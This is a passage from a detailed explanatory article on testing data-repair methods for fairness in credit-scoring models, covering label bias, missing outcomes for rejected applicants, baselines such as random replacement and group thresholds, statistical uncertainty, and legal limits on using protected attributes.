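| Equal true and false positive rates | Yes | No | No |
| Giving B's recorded repayers more weight | Yes | Yes | No |

Equal false positive rates fail as a test of fairness when the labels are wrong. In the first example, wrong labels made a perfect model seem to approve 30% of B's defaulters.

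Weighting fails when two biases cancel out in the recorded repayment rate. Suppose 100 of B's 400 borrowers are good risks and 300 are bad, and A has the same repayment rate of 25%. If two thirds of the bad risks are missing from B's data and half of the good ones have the wrong label, the data contain 50 recorded repayers among 200 people, which is still 25%. A method that compares the groups' rates therefore changes nothing. But because half of the good risks are recorded as defaulters, approving them fits the data no better than refusing them. Blum and Stangl's weights differ from Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, which lowers A's weighted repayment rate as well as raising B's, even if A's records are correct.

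Blum and Stangl reject equal approval rates in all three cases, which looks like a mistake for mislabelling alone. Changing a label does not change how many people a rule approves, so the best rule still approves equal shares of both groups, and the inequality above is enough to recover it. This matters because most repairs made before training aim for equal approval rates. It is also consistent with a simulated lender in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, where the only two methods that countered mislabelled outcomes were leaving out the protected attribute and equalizing approval rates after training.

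The theorem may be of little use when the bias is mild. Under its assumptions, ordinary training goes wrong only if B's good risks have more recorded defaults than recorded repayments. With η = 0.25, this happens only if more than a third of B's repayers are wrongly labeled as defaulters. In the first example, 48 of 288 repayers, or one in six, are mislabeled, so ordinary training would find the best rule on its own.

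A lender that needs an 80% chance of repayment is more exposed to biased labels. If B's good risks repay 90% of the time and one in six of those repayments is recorded as a default, their recorded repayment rate is 75%, and the lender refuses them all. Blum and Stangl count every error equally, so their theorem does not cover this lender. Real borrowers also vary in risk much more than the theorem's two types do. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that even weak label bias had a sizable effect on fairness, and that mislabelling members of a group did more harm than leaving them out of the data.

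The most important assumption is that the most accurate model treats the groups equally. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Mohit Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of data and any class of models, but still relies on this assumption. In the first example, 80% of group A and 72% of group B were good risks, so requiring equal approval rates would rule out even a perfect model.

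### When the mix of applicants changes

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, examined a different problem. They assumed that the labels are correct but that the training data contain the groups in the wrong proportions. They then asked whether a model with equal error rates in both groups makes fewer errors in the population where the lender will use it. With two groups, it makes at least as many errors overall if

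A's share of that population ≥ (e<sub>B</sub> − e) / (e<sub>B</sub> − e<sub>A</sub>),

where e<sub>A</sub> and e<sub>B</sub> are the ordinary model's error rates and e is the fairer model's rate in both groups. Suppose the ordinary model is wrong about 20% of A and 35% of B, and the fairer one is wrong about 27% of each. The limit is then 8/15, or 53%. If A makes up 60% of applicants, equalizing the rates raises the overall error rate from 26% to 27%. If the groups are the same size, it lowers the rate from 27.5% to 27%.

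Maity and colleagues also proved when a fairness constraint fully recovers the best model. The best model must be fair, and if the constraint is equalized odds, it is then enough that the sampling leaves the overall repayment rate unchanged. Lending data often fail the second condition, because borrowers who have passed a credit check usually repay more often than applicants in general.

A test on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants, shows how the choice of test data can reverse a result. It compared a fairer model, trained with a tight equalized odds constraint, with a model trained with a loose one. On test data with the original mix of people, the fairer model was less accurate, at 66.0% against 66.8%. When four groups, defined by sex and race, had equal numbers in the test data, the fairer model was more accurate, at 65.2% against 63.4%. No labels were corrected. A lender would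 get this benefit only if its future applicants included more people from the groups that its data under-represent.

### Tests with cleaner labels

Measuring the effect of biased labels directly requires data with both a biased and a correct label for each person. Wick and colleagues created such data by simulation. They also treated the COMPAS labels as correct and added bias to a copy of them. They then trained models on the biased labels, with and without fairness methods, including Kamiran and Calders' reweighing.

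When the researchers scored the models on the biased labels, the fairer ones were sometimes less accurate, as in most earlier studies. On the correct labels, the fairer models were more accurate, especially when the labels used for training were more biased. (Accuracy here is an F1 score averaged over both classes.) But the researchers had built this data so that the groups did not truly differ. When they kept the real group differences in the COMPAS data, fairness reduced accuracy even on the correct labels if the added bias was small, and improved it only if the added bias was large.

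Wick and colleagues then removed some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases from the training data, as well as mislabelling others. Reweighing now overcorrected and put the other group at a disadvantage. They avoided this with a method that equalized the groups' average scores on a separate set of people without labels. A lender could use the applicants it rejected, since it knows their features, but the method works only if the groups really are equally creditworthy.

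Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, started from real data sets with little difference between groups, treated them as fair, and added bias only to the training data. For label bias, they subtracted points from the disadvantaged group's scores, such as exam grades, before applying the pass mark, so people near the mark were the most likely to fail as a result. They found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the unbiased test data. How well each fairness method worked depended on the type of bias. As with Wick and colleagues' first test, the choice of data makes the favourable result more likely, because a fair model is also a correct one when the groups barely differ.

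*A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders, 2022) uses biased human judgements instead of simulated ones. The dataset covers 856 school students, half of them girls, and its correct label shows whether each student passed an exam. To create the biased label, the researchers asked volunteers to rank eight students at a time by expected performance, based on a short profile of each. The researchers then labelled the bottom two "fail" and the top two "pass", and kept the real results for the other four. Among students who had really passed, 30% of boys and 15% of girls were labelled "fail".

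These errors violate Blum and Stangl's assumption that wrong labels fall at random within a group. Volunteers were especially likely to give a "fail" label to students who studied little or drank a lot, and many of those students were boys. Volunteers also made errors in the other direction, giving a "pass" label to some students who had failed the exam.

*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024), a thesis, reports how four fairness methods performed after training on the biased labels. When the test labels were biased too, relabelling narrowed the gap between boys and girls with little apparent loss of accuracy. On the real exam results, it was less accurate than no repair. (The thesis contradicts this by also describing the unrepaired model as the least accurate, but it concludes that relabelling reduced accuracy.) A method that corrects labels by comparing similar boys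 and girls did better, particularly with logistic regression. Relabelling gave boys a fairer share of passes but often gave them to the wrong boys. A lender could likewise approve the right number of people from group B and still refuse many of that group's good payers.

Here, measuring accuracy on biased labels made relabelling look better than it is, which weakens the argument that such labels always make a repair look worse. But the benchmark is small, and guessing exam results is quite different from recording whether someone repaid a loan.

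### Repayment is not a judgement

The argument about biased labels is strongest when the label is a past decision, such as whom a company hired or a bank approved. A prejudiced loan officer can refuse a good applicant, and a model trained on that refusal will repeat the mistake. Repayment is different because the lender observes whether the borrower repaid. The thesis by Lenders treats a bank's decision as the label that may be biased, and suggests using the repayment records of approved borrowers as a source of fair labels.

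Credit data sets contain both kinds of label.

| Data set | What the label records | Type of label |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese card data | Whether the client defaulted | Observed outcome |
| Home Credit | Whether the client had difficulty repaying | Observed outcome |
| German Credit | Whether the loan was good or bad | Usually treated as an observed outcome |
| Credit Approval | Whether the bank accepted a card application | Past decision |
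| Wisconsin mortgages | Whether the lender granted the loan | Past decision |

Lower accuracy on the last two may mean that the model has stopped copying unfair decisions. On the first three, that explanation needs evidence that something other than creditworthiness affected the recorded defaults. There are three main possibilities, with different consequences for the lender.

When servicing loans, a lender might let some borrowers postpone a missed payment but record others as being in default. And if default is defined as three missed payments in a row, the label marks as a bad risk even a borrower who later pays everything back. In these cases the record can be wrong about whether the lender lost money. The lender can correct it from the payment history, which is different from changing a test label to match repaired training data.

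**Loan terms.** A three-year loan of $10,000 costs about $323 a month at 10% interest and $372 at 20%. Someone who can spare only $350 a month will repay the first loan and default on the second. If an earlier lender charged members of B more than equally risky members of A, their defaults are real but overstate the risk of lending to them on fair terms.

If employers dismiss members of group B first in a recession, more borrowers from B will default. Those defaults are recorded correctly even though their cause is unfair, and new borrowers from B may face the same risk.

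The opposing view is that an observed default is a real loss, whatever caused it. With the profit and loss figures from the first section, approving the 48 disputed borrowers earns 4,800 dollars if they repay and loses 19,200 if they default. Defaults also hurt the borrowers themselves. This view is convincing when the cause is hardship that is likely to continue. It is weaker when the cause is the loan's terms, because a lender cannot infer from the old default rate how many borrowers would default at a lower price.

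A lender could test whether terms or servicing explain a gap between groups A and B by comparing members who had similar finances, the same monthly payment and the same treatment after a missed payment. Without that evidence, biased labels are only a possible explanation for the losses in tests on repayment data, and those losses remain the best available estimate of the real loss.

### No outcomes for rejected applicants

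Applicants who would have repaid a loan but were refused one in the past have the most to gain from a fairer model. They have no repayment record, so they do not appear in the test data.

Suppose the 1,000 borrowers in the running example came from 800 applicants in A and 1,000 in B, so the earlier lender refused 200 and 600 people. Suppose half of those refused would have repaid, and the new model would refuse them all again. Among recorded borrowers, the model approves 83% of A's good payers and 71% of B's. Counting refused applicants too, it approves 400 of 580 good payers in A, or 69%, and 170 of 540 in B, or 31%. The true gap is three times as large as the measured one. Because the test has no outcomes for refused applicants, it could not measure the profit from a repair that approved some of B's 300 missing good payers, or the losses from one that approved the 300 who would not have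 repaid.

How well a lender can estimate the missing outcomes of refused applicants depends on why it refused them. If it decided only from recorded features, approved borrowers with similar features can serve as a guide. If loan officers also used unrecorded information, they may have approved only the most reliable people with weak files. Those borrowers would make rejected applicants with similar files look safer than they are.

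*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data on this problem. Monedo, an online lender, provided records of applications for small loans in Spain, of which 39,579 were accepted and 18,047 rejected. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. In this random group, 66% of borrowers missed payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% in the ordinary accepted group. The random group therefore produced about 1,300 bad loans, which helps explain why few lenders run such experiments.

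Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. Together with the two default rates, this implies that roughly 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted. Most rejections were therefore correct, but roughly 16% to 27% of rejected applicants would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to test several ways of dealing with rejected applicants, most of which involve guessing whether those applicants would have repaid. The table shows the AUC for each method and the share of loans that would go bad if the lender approved the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

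| Method | How it works | AUC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | Trains only on accepted borrowers | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | Assumes every refusal was right | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff | Labels them good or bad by their predicted risk | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | Labels them at random within bands of predicted risk | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Two-step Heckman model | Models the lender's approvals as well as repayment | 0.803 | 23.8% |
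| Reweighting | Gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the whole population | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels a selected few | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The reweighting here corrects for who received a loan, and has nothing to do with group fairness. Bias-aware self-learning, the researchers' own method, has four steps:

1. Leave out the rejected applicants who are most unlike accepted borrowers, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who are most like them, because they add little.
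2. Use a simple model to label only the applicants with the most extreme scores, with more "bad" labels than "good" ones.
3. Add them to the training data and train a more powerful model.
4. Repeat until the estimated performance stops improving.

With this method, the share of loans that go bad is only 1.8 percentage points lower than when the lender ignores rejected applicants. In simulations, the method recovered about a quarter of the loss caused by missing outcomes. Labelling more applicants brought the training data closer to the full population but made predictions worse, because the guessed labels contained too many errors.

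Missing outcomes did more damage to the measurement of accuracy. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested a model only on accepted borrowers, its estimated AUC was typically off by 0.123. They reduced the error to 0.011 by including rejected applicants in the test. They drew a random outcome for each rejected applicant based on the risk predicted by an earlier model, calculated the AUC for the whole group, and averaged it over many draws. The method needs reasonable predictions for rejected applicants, but in simulations it beat testing on accepted borrowers alone even when those predictions were poor.

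An error of 0.123 is several times larger than most of the AUC losses from reweighing for fairness, which were 0.01 to 0.03. Some of the error may cancel when a lender compares two models on the same borrowers. This is less likely when one model would approve many people whom the earlier lender refused, and approving more of them is often the purpose of a repair.

The researchers estimated that the better test would add 29.27 dollars of profit per loan by helping the lender choose how many applicants to approve, while better training would add 2.97 dollars. The first figure seems too high, because it is 7.8% of their average loan of 375 dollars, and the largest gain they report elsewhere is 5.67%, or about 21 dollars. Even so, better testing was worth several times as much as better training. They did not report results by race, sex or age, so the study does not show whether missing outcomes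 make the loss from fairness repairs look larger or smaller.

### What a thin credit file cannot show

Lenders also know less about some applicants than others, a third problem that complete and correct outcomes would not solve. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) is about the link between such differences in data and disparities in consumer credit. If the incomplete financial histories that Purdue University's researchers studied are more common in one group, that group's good payers are harder to identify.

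Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, half of the people have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half a 50% chance. A's files show which half each person belongs to, while B's files contain too little information to tell. A model correctly gives A's members scores of 90% or 50%, and gives everyone in B the average, 70%. A lender with a threshold of 80% approves half of A and nobody in B, although the groups are equally creditworthy.

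A repair can raise B's scores or lower the standard for B, but it cannot separate B's safer half from its riskier half. With the same profit and loss figures as before, approving everyone in B would lose an average of 50 dollars per loan, while approving only the safer half would earn an average of 50 dollars, as it does in A.

Rewriting the existing columns cannot solve this. A repaired feature is calculated from the original features and the applicant's group, possibly with random noise, so it cannot contain more information about repayment than they do. Weights, changed labels and synthetic rows have the same limit, because they leave the lender with the same facts about a new applicant. To find B's safer borrowers, the lender needs new information, such as rent payment records or bank transactions.

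## Which tests show the trade-off honestly?

Many tests of data repair compare one repaired model with one unrepaired model at a single threshold. The repair may then get credit for a gain that the lender could have achieved by approving people at random or moving a threshold, or that came from luck in how the data were split. A sound test rules out these explanations one at a time and shows what happened to each group.

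### Random approval as a baseline

Approving everyone removes every gap in approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. A lender can therefore make any model look fairer by ignoring some of its predictions. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this as a baseline. It replaces a random share of a model's predictions with the most common outcome in the data, starting at 10% and rising to 100%. This traces a line from the original model to one that gives everyone the same answer.

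Repayment is the most common outcome in the running example, so Fairea replaces predictions with approvals. Replacing a random half of them raises A's approval rate from 75% to 87.5% and B's from 55% to 77.5%. The gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10, while accuracy falls only from 75% to 73.5%. If a repair leaves the same gap but is no more than 73.5% accurate, the lender could do as well by approving a random half of applicants and using the original predictions for the rest.

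Fairea sorts results into five regions. The examples in the table are possible results for a repair of this model.

| Region | Accuracy | Gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Narrows | 76% accurate, gap of 0.15 |
| Good trade-off | Falls, but stays above the line | Narrows | 74.5% accurate, gap of 0.10 |
| Poor trade-off | Falls below the line | Narrows | 73% accurate, gap of 0.10 |
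| Inverted trade-off | Rises | Widens | 76% accurate, gap of 0.24 |
| Lose-lose | Falls | Widens | 74% accurate, gap of 0.24 |

By this standard, Kamiran and Calders' preferential sampling did well on Adult Income. It closed 80% of the gap between men and women with 84.3% accuracy. Random replacement would have been 78.3% accurate for the same reduction in the gap.

Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods and found that 15% of cases had a worse trade-off than the baseline and another 34% were lose-lose, meaning that accuracy fell and bias rose. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 versions of 12 methods with seven models and five data sets, including German Credit. Reweighing had the best record, with a win-win or good trade-off in 77% of runs and a lose-lose result in 12%, compared with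 25% lose-lose across all methods.

That 25% may partly reflect chance, because the study counted each of 50 runs separately. Even a repair that did nothing would score slightly above or below the original model's average in each run. If accuracy and the gap varied independently, about a quarter of that repair's runs would be lose-lose and another quarter win-win. Reweighing clearly did better than this. One version of calibrated equalized odds, a method applied after training, did much worse, with 68% of its runs lose-lose.

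How hard the baseline is to beat depends on the measure. Replacing half the predictions in the running example lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points but lowers balanced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.61, so a repair that halves the gap can lower balanced accuracy by almost 0.11 and still beat the baseline. The accuracy baseline is hard to beat when few borrowers default, because approving everyone is then almost as accurate as using a model. This may be one reason Chen and colleagues found worse trade-offs on data sets where one outcome is rare.

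A test that measures profit needs a different trivial policy for comparison. Replacing half the decisions with approvals halves the gap but, with the profit and loss figures from the first section, would turn a profit of 17,000 dollars into a loss of 11,500. Replacing half with refusals also halves the gap and leaves a profit of 8,500 dollars. With a repair that halves the gap, the lender should therefore earn more than 8,500 dollars.

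Fairea does not work for every measure. Approving everyone gives perfect recall for repayers and closes the gap in recall, so there is no trade-off to compare with. Fairea also fails for the difference in error rates, because approving everyone widens that gap. The model misclassifies 22% of A and 30% of B, while approving everyone would misclassify 20% of A and 40% of B.

Beating random replacement is only a minimum requirement for a repair. Xiao and colleagues report that their method, Correlation Tuning, beat a trade-off baseline in 79.9% of cases, but the best competing methods were only three percentage points behind. A lender choosing between repairs that all meet the minimum needs a stricter comparison.

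### Comparing curves instead of points

Suppose one repair gives 74% accuracy with a gap of 0.10, and another gives 72% with a gap of 0.04. Neither is better on both measures. Goethals and colleagues point out that most methods fail to reach their fairness target, so a comparison of accuracy is often between repairs that have removed different amounts of bias.

A lender can show the trade-off honestly by running each method at several repair strengths and approval thresholds, then plotting the method's best accuracy at each size of gap between groups. The lender should choose the settings on validation data and draw the curve on test data.

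Some repairs, such as partial rank repair, already have adjustable strength. A lender can also weaken reweighing by moving each weight part of the way from 1 to its full value. In the running example, moving halfway gives weighted repayment rates of 76% in A and 66% in B, halving the original gap. A method whose curve lies above another's throughout is better at every gap, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on how large a gap the lender will accept.

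### Is the repair better than moving thresholds?

A test should also compare the repaired model with the simplest use of the original scores, which is to set a separate threshold for each group. If the lender lowers B's threshold and approves 47 more people, 30 of whom repay, B's true and false positive rates match A's. If the lender can make only 670 loans, it can instead move 29 of them from A to B. The 29 lowest-scoring people approved in A include 22 repayers, while the next 29 people in B include 19, so three fewer borrowers repay.

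| | Loans | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 670 | 83% | 71% | 75.0% | $17,000 |
| Lower threshold for B | 717 | 83% | 83% | 76.3% | $13,200 |
| 29 loans moved from A to B | 670 | 79% | 79% | 74.4% | $15,500 |

A repair that equalized true positive rates and approved 717 people while keeping accuracy at 75% would be less accurate than the new threshold, which needs no repair. Comparing accuracy only before and after the repair would miss this. The table also shows why the number of loans matters. The second policy has the highest accuracy but the lowest profit. Most of its 47 extra loans are repaid, which raises accuracy, but the 17 defaults cost more than the 30 repaid loans earn.

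Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, fixed the number of selections for four policy problems in which an organization could help only a limited number of people. They chose group thresholds that equalized true positive rates, counted how many people these selected from each group, and applied those counts to data from a later period. The thresholds consistently removed the disparities. Many of the other methods, which included six kinds of resampling, gave inconsistent results.

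### Unprocessing

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that two errors in earlier studies made thresholds look worse than they are. First, the studies usually set thresholds to close the whole gap in error rates but let other methods leave part of it. Closing the gap completely can force a lender to make some decisions at random, which allowing a small gap may avoid. Second, the methods often started from different models. If a fairness method uses a powerful learning algorithm and the thresholds are applied to a model trained with a weak one, the comparison mostly measures the difference between the algorithms.

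Their test removes both differences:

1. Take the scores of every model, repaired or not, and choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This is "unprocessing".
2. Pick the model that is now the most accurate, since it has the best scores.
3. For each size of gap that the lender might allow, choose the group thresholds that give this model the highest accuracy.
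4. Check on new data whether any other model has higher accuracy at the same gap.

Suppose an unrepaired model is 76% accurate and a repaired one is 74% accurate with a smaller gap. If unprocessing raises the repaired model's accuracy to only 75%, its scores are worse than the unrepaired model's, and setting thresholds on the unrepaired model will probably give better results. If unprocessing raises it to 77%, the repair or its learning algorithm has produced better scores, which the lender can use with or without a fairness target.

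Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on US census surveys and a medical survey. On each of their five main data sets, they compared 1,000 models built from 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. Setting thresholds on the single most accurate model matched or beat all the others at every gap, within the margin of error. The two repairs they tested did poorly. Learned fair representations could reach small gaps but lost a lot of accuracy. The other repair was the correlation remover, which subtracts the part of each feature correlated with the protected attribute.

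Repair still helped on two of the five data sets, where the most accurate scores came from a model trained on data from the correlation remover. The best policy there was to repair the data and then apply thresholds. However, none of the data concerned lending, and the study measured fairness only by error rates, whereas most repairs are designed to equalize approval rates.

The theory suggests when to expect the same result elsewhere. Group thresholds are close to optimal if the scores are close to the true probabilities. In 2017, Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases where thresholds do worse than methods applied during training, but *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* found no sign of such cases in real data. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) adds that thresholds can match methods applied during training if the scores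 are right on average within a rich enough set of subgroups. A lender with few records, or with short credit histories for one group, may not have scores that accurate.

The weak results may also come from the particular repairs tested rather than from the idea of changing the data before training. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives a way of resampling the training data that aims to produce the same optimal classifier as the best thresholds.

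Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) object in *ABCFair* that group thresholds require each person's protected attribute for every prediction, which is often infeasible. They add that in high-stakes cases a person may make the final decision after looking at the score, so fair yes-or-no answers are not enough. The first objection favours reweighing, which can work without the attribute when the decision is made. It does not favour rank repair, which needs the attribute for each new applicant, as thresholds do. A lender should compare methods that use the same information, and use group thresholds to measure what it gives up if it cannot adopt them.

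*Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) found that two methods applied during training had better trade-off curves than its own data repair. It still argues for repair because an organization that releases data can repair them first, so that others can train models without expertise in fairness. This advantage matters more to a credit bureau that supplies many lenders than to a lender that trains its own model.

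### How much of the difference is luck?

Researchers often test repairs on too few people to measure a gap precisely. A 30% test split of German Credit holds about 60 women and 150 men who are good risks. If the model approves around 80% of each, the standard error of the equal opportunity difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 60 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 150) = 0.061,

so the gap is uncertain by about 0.12 either way. That is larger than many reported improvements. FairMask, for example, narrowed this gap on German Credit by three percentage points. To measure a gap to within 0.03, a lender would need 16 times as many borrowers in the test set, or about 4,800.

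Repeating the split helps, but less than the number of repeats suggests, because 20 or 50 random splits all draw on the same 1,000 borrowers. German Credit has only about 200 women and 500 men who are good risks, so the gap would still be uncertain by about 0.07 even if the lender tested on all 1,000 borrowers. A significance test that treats 50 overlapping splits as 50 separate experiments can show that a repair works on these borrowers, but it is much weaker evidence that the repair would work on the next thousand.

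The lender should also calculate the uncertainty of the change, since both models are tested on the same people. Suppose that after a repair, the model approves five more of the 60 women and its other decisions about good payers stay the same. The gap narrows by 0.08, with an uncertainty of about 0.07 either way. A bootstrap can calculate this uncertainty for any measure. It draws test borrowers at random with replacement, keeping both models' decisions for each borrower together, then recalculates the change. Repeating this many times shows how much the change varies. The lender still needs to retrain on several splits to measure how much the model itself varies.

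Formal tests check only whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin developed such tests for credit scoring, together with plots that show which features are linked to unfairness. According to the summary in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, they found that removing a suspect feature and retraining may fail to restore fairness and can reduce accuracy considerably. Neutralizing the feature in the existing model sometimes improved fairness with little loss of accuracy.

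*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* also proposes a test that needs no threshold. It ranks the errors in the predicted probabilities, compares them between groups, and then shuffles the group labels many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. On US mortgage data, the test rejected fairness for all four models it covered, from logistic regression to a neural network. The paper's simulations also showed that unequal group sizes can reverse which of two models appears fairer.

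A model can be unfair even if a test finds no significant gap. If the true gap in the German Credit example were 0.10, a test at the usual 5% level would detect it only about 37% of the time. A lender that repaired its data and then reported "no significant difference" might have too small a sample. A confidence interval is more informative because it shows how large a gap would be consistent with the data.

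### The trouble with German Credit

More splits cannot fix errors in the records. Cruz and Hardt left German Credit out of their study because it is small, dates from 1973 to 1975 and has coding problems that make it impossible to recover each borrower's sex. They cite a 2019 report by the statistician Ulrike Grömping, who found that the widely used version of the data describes many codes incorrectly. One code for marital status and sex covers single men as well as women who are or have been married.

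Studies that report a gap "between men and women" on German Credit therefore compare mixed groups. Mixing usually makes a gap look smaller. If 30% of the people recorded as women were men, a true gap of 0.10 would look like 0.07. A repair for sex would also adjust the wrong people's records. The results for age in Moldovan and in Kozodoi and colleagues do not have this problem. But the bank made the loans half a century ago, so the data set is still a poor basis for choosing a repair.

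### Who gained and who lost?

In the running example, a lender could close the gap in true positive rates by refusing 60 more of A's good payers. Both groups would then have a rate of 71%, and nobody in B would be better off. Researchers call this levelling down. The equal opportunity difference would be the same if the lender instead closed the gap by approving more of B's good payers.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how fairness methods change each group's rate of favourable decisions. They applied eight methods to 32 tasks, each with one protected attribute, and repeated each test on 20 random splits of the data. Only one of the five data sets, German Credit, concerned lending. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the better-off group's rate fell significantly in 52% of cases and rose in 7%. The worse-off group's rate rose in 64% and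 fell in 3%. Earlier studies of image and language models had found that fairness methods often harmed every group, but that was rare here.

The table shows the average results for three repairs made before training, with the favourable outcome as the positive class.

| | True positive rate, better-off group | True positive rate, worse-off group | False positive rate, better-off group | False positive rate, worse-off group |
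|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70% | 61% | 33% | 23% |
| Reweighing | 65% | 66% | 29% | 27% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 67% | 69% | 30% | 28% |
| LTDD | 66% | 65% | 30% | 26% |

With reweighing, about half of the reduction in the gap between the groups' true positive rates came from a fall in the better-off group's rate. These figures are averages over very different tasks, so a gap near zero in the table may be the result of gaps in opposite directions that cancel out.

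Chen and colleagues count a higher false positive rate as a benefit because it means more favourable decisions, but in lending it also means more loans to people who default. A lender should therefore report separately how many more good payers and how many more defaulters it approves in each group after repairing the data.

The pattern they describe as zero-sum doesn't have to be. In the earlier table, lowering B's threshold took nothing from A but reduced the lender's profit by 3,800 dollars. Moving 29 loans from A to B cost the lender less, but 22 of A's good payers lost their loans. Whether A loses loans depends mainly on whether the lender can make more loans in total.

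In the 2025 study, Chen and colleagues also tried to avoid harming the better-off group. They used MirrorFair, which combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on a copy in which everyone's group is switched. They applied it only to the worse-off group and kept the original decisions for everyone else. Compared with applying MirrorFair to everyone, this gave the better-off group more favourable decisions in 19 of the 32 tasks and left accuracy about the same in 28. The gap in approval rates was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in one. The overall share of favourable decisions rose by 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.3, so a lender with 10,000 applicants would have to fund about 100 more loans.

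### What refused applicants would have to change

Equal approval rates can also leave refused applicants with unequal chances of getting a loan later. In the earlier example with five incomes per group, a single cut-off of 43,750 dollars refuses three members of B and one of A. Refused people in each group need 13,750 dollars more income on average to qualify. Full rank repair equalizes the approval rates but changes the cut-off to 35,000 dollars for B and 52,500 for A. The refused members of B then need 10,000 dollars more on average, and those of A need 15,000.

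Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested this on four credit data sets and Adult Income. They repaired the data by reweighing, uniform resampling and preferential resampling, which adds or removes people near the threshold. They then used three search methods to find changes that would reverse a refusal, and measured how much more the disadvantaged group had to change. Their main measure was the average change across all features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range.

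On average, the disadvantaged group's extra burden rose from 0.0076 without repair to 0.0121 with reweighing and 0.0125 with uniform resampling. With 20 features, that is a rise from 15% to about 25% of one feature's range. The repairs differed significantly on this measure. Preferential resampling did better than no repair on two other measures, the number of features to change and how far the new score lands above the threshold, but the repairs did not differ significantly on either. Preferential resampling also overcorrected on Adult Income, where the true positive rate for women rose to between 1.6 and 1.8 times the rate for men.

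The study may also have swapped the good and bad outcomes in two of its data sets. Before any repair, its models gave Taiwanese women the positive prediction 0.57 to 0.72 times as often as men. Other studies found that ordinary models approve about nine in ten of these clients, and that the rates for men and women differ by only a few percentage points. In the other data set, people with short credit histories got the positive prediction about 1.7 times as often as people with long ones. Both results make more sense if "positive" meant default. In that case, the "refused" applicants were the safe ones, and the changes the study found to get them a positive prediction would have made them look risky.

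The samples were also small. The German Credit test set had only 14 refused applicants in the disadvantaged group and 22 in the other. The study is a good reason to check what refused applicants would have to change to be approved, but it is weak evidence that any particular repair makes those changes fairer or less fair.

### A checklist for lenders

A random split tests a model on borrowers from the same years as its training data, but a lender will use the model on later applicants. If defaults rise or the mix of applicants changes, the old weights, ranks and thresholds may no longer fit. Testing on a later period, as Lamba and colleagues did, therefore suits lenders better than a random split. The test loans must also be old enough for defaults to have shown up, which may rule out the newest ones.

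- Train on older loans, choose settings on the next period and test once on later loans, without letting repaired or copied rows leak into the test.
- State which outcome is positive, what the label records and how accurate and profitable it would be to approve everyone.
- Give the original and repaired models the same learning algorithm and the same amount of tuning.
- Include random replacement and group thresholds as baselines, even if the lender cannot use the thresholds in practice.
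- Compare models at the same number of loans, and repeat this for several numbers and several strengths of repair.
- Report the number of good payers and defaulters in each group, with an interval for every change in a gap.
- Show how many good payers and defaulters each model approves in each group.
- Calculate profit with more than one assumption about what a default costs.
- Check what refused applicants in each group would need to change to get a loan.

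## May a lender use race, sex or age to repair its data?

In the United States, a lender may use an applicant's age in a statistically sound credit score, but it may not use race or sex. The law is much less clear on whether a lender may use race or sex only to repair its training data, if the finished model never receives either. Much depends on whether the lender must know each new applicant's race or sex to apply the repair.

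| Method | Past borrowers' groups | Each new applicant's group |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing, resampling, relabelling | Needed | Not needed if the model leaves out the attribute |
| Rank repair | Needed | Needed |
| LTDD (subtracting the part of a feature that the group predicts) | Needed | Needed |
| Separate thresholds for each group | Needed | Needed |

With rank repair, two people with the same income can get opposite decisions because of their group. In the earlier example, an income of $44,000 is enough for a member of B but not for a member of A. Reweighing avoids this if the finished model doesn't use group membership, but the repair is then weaker.

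### Does hiding the attribute make treatment equal?

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that reducing unequal outcomes between groups often does not require treating the groups differently. They examine "disparate learning processes", which use the protected attribute in training but withhold it from the finished model. Reweighing is one such process if the model leaves out the attribute.

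Sometimes the other features identify the group exactly. If g(x) is the group that features x imply, a lender can rewrite any rule that uses the group z as one that does not:

f(x, z) = f(x, g(x)).

A powerful enough model can then treat the groups differently without receiving the attribute. Lenders would have a reason to add columns that predict the group but not repayment, because those columns would help close the gap between groups.

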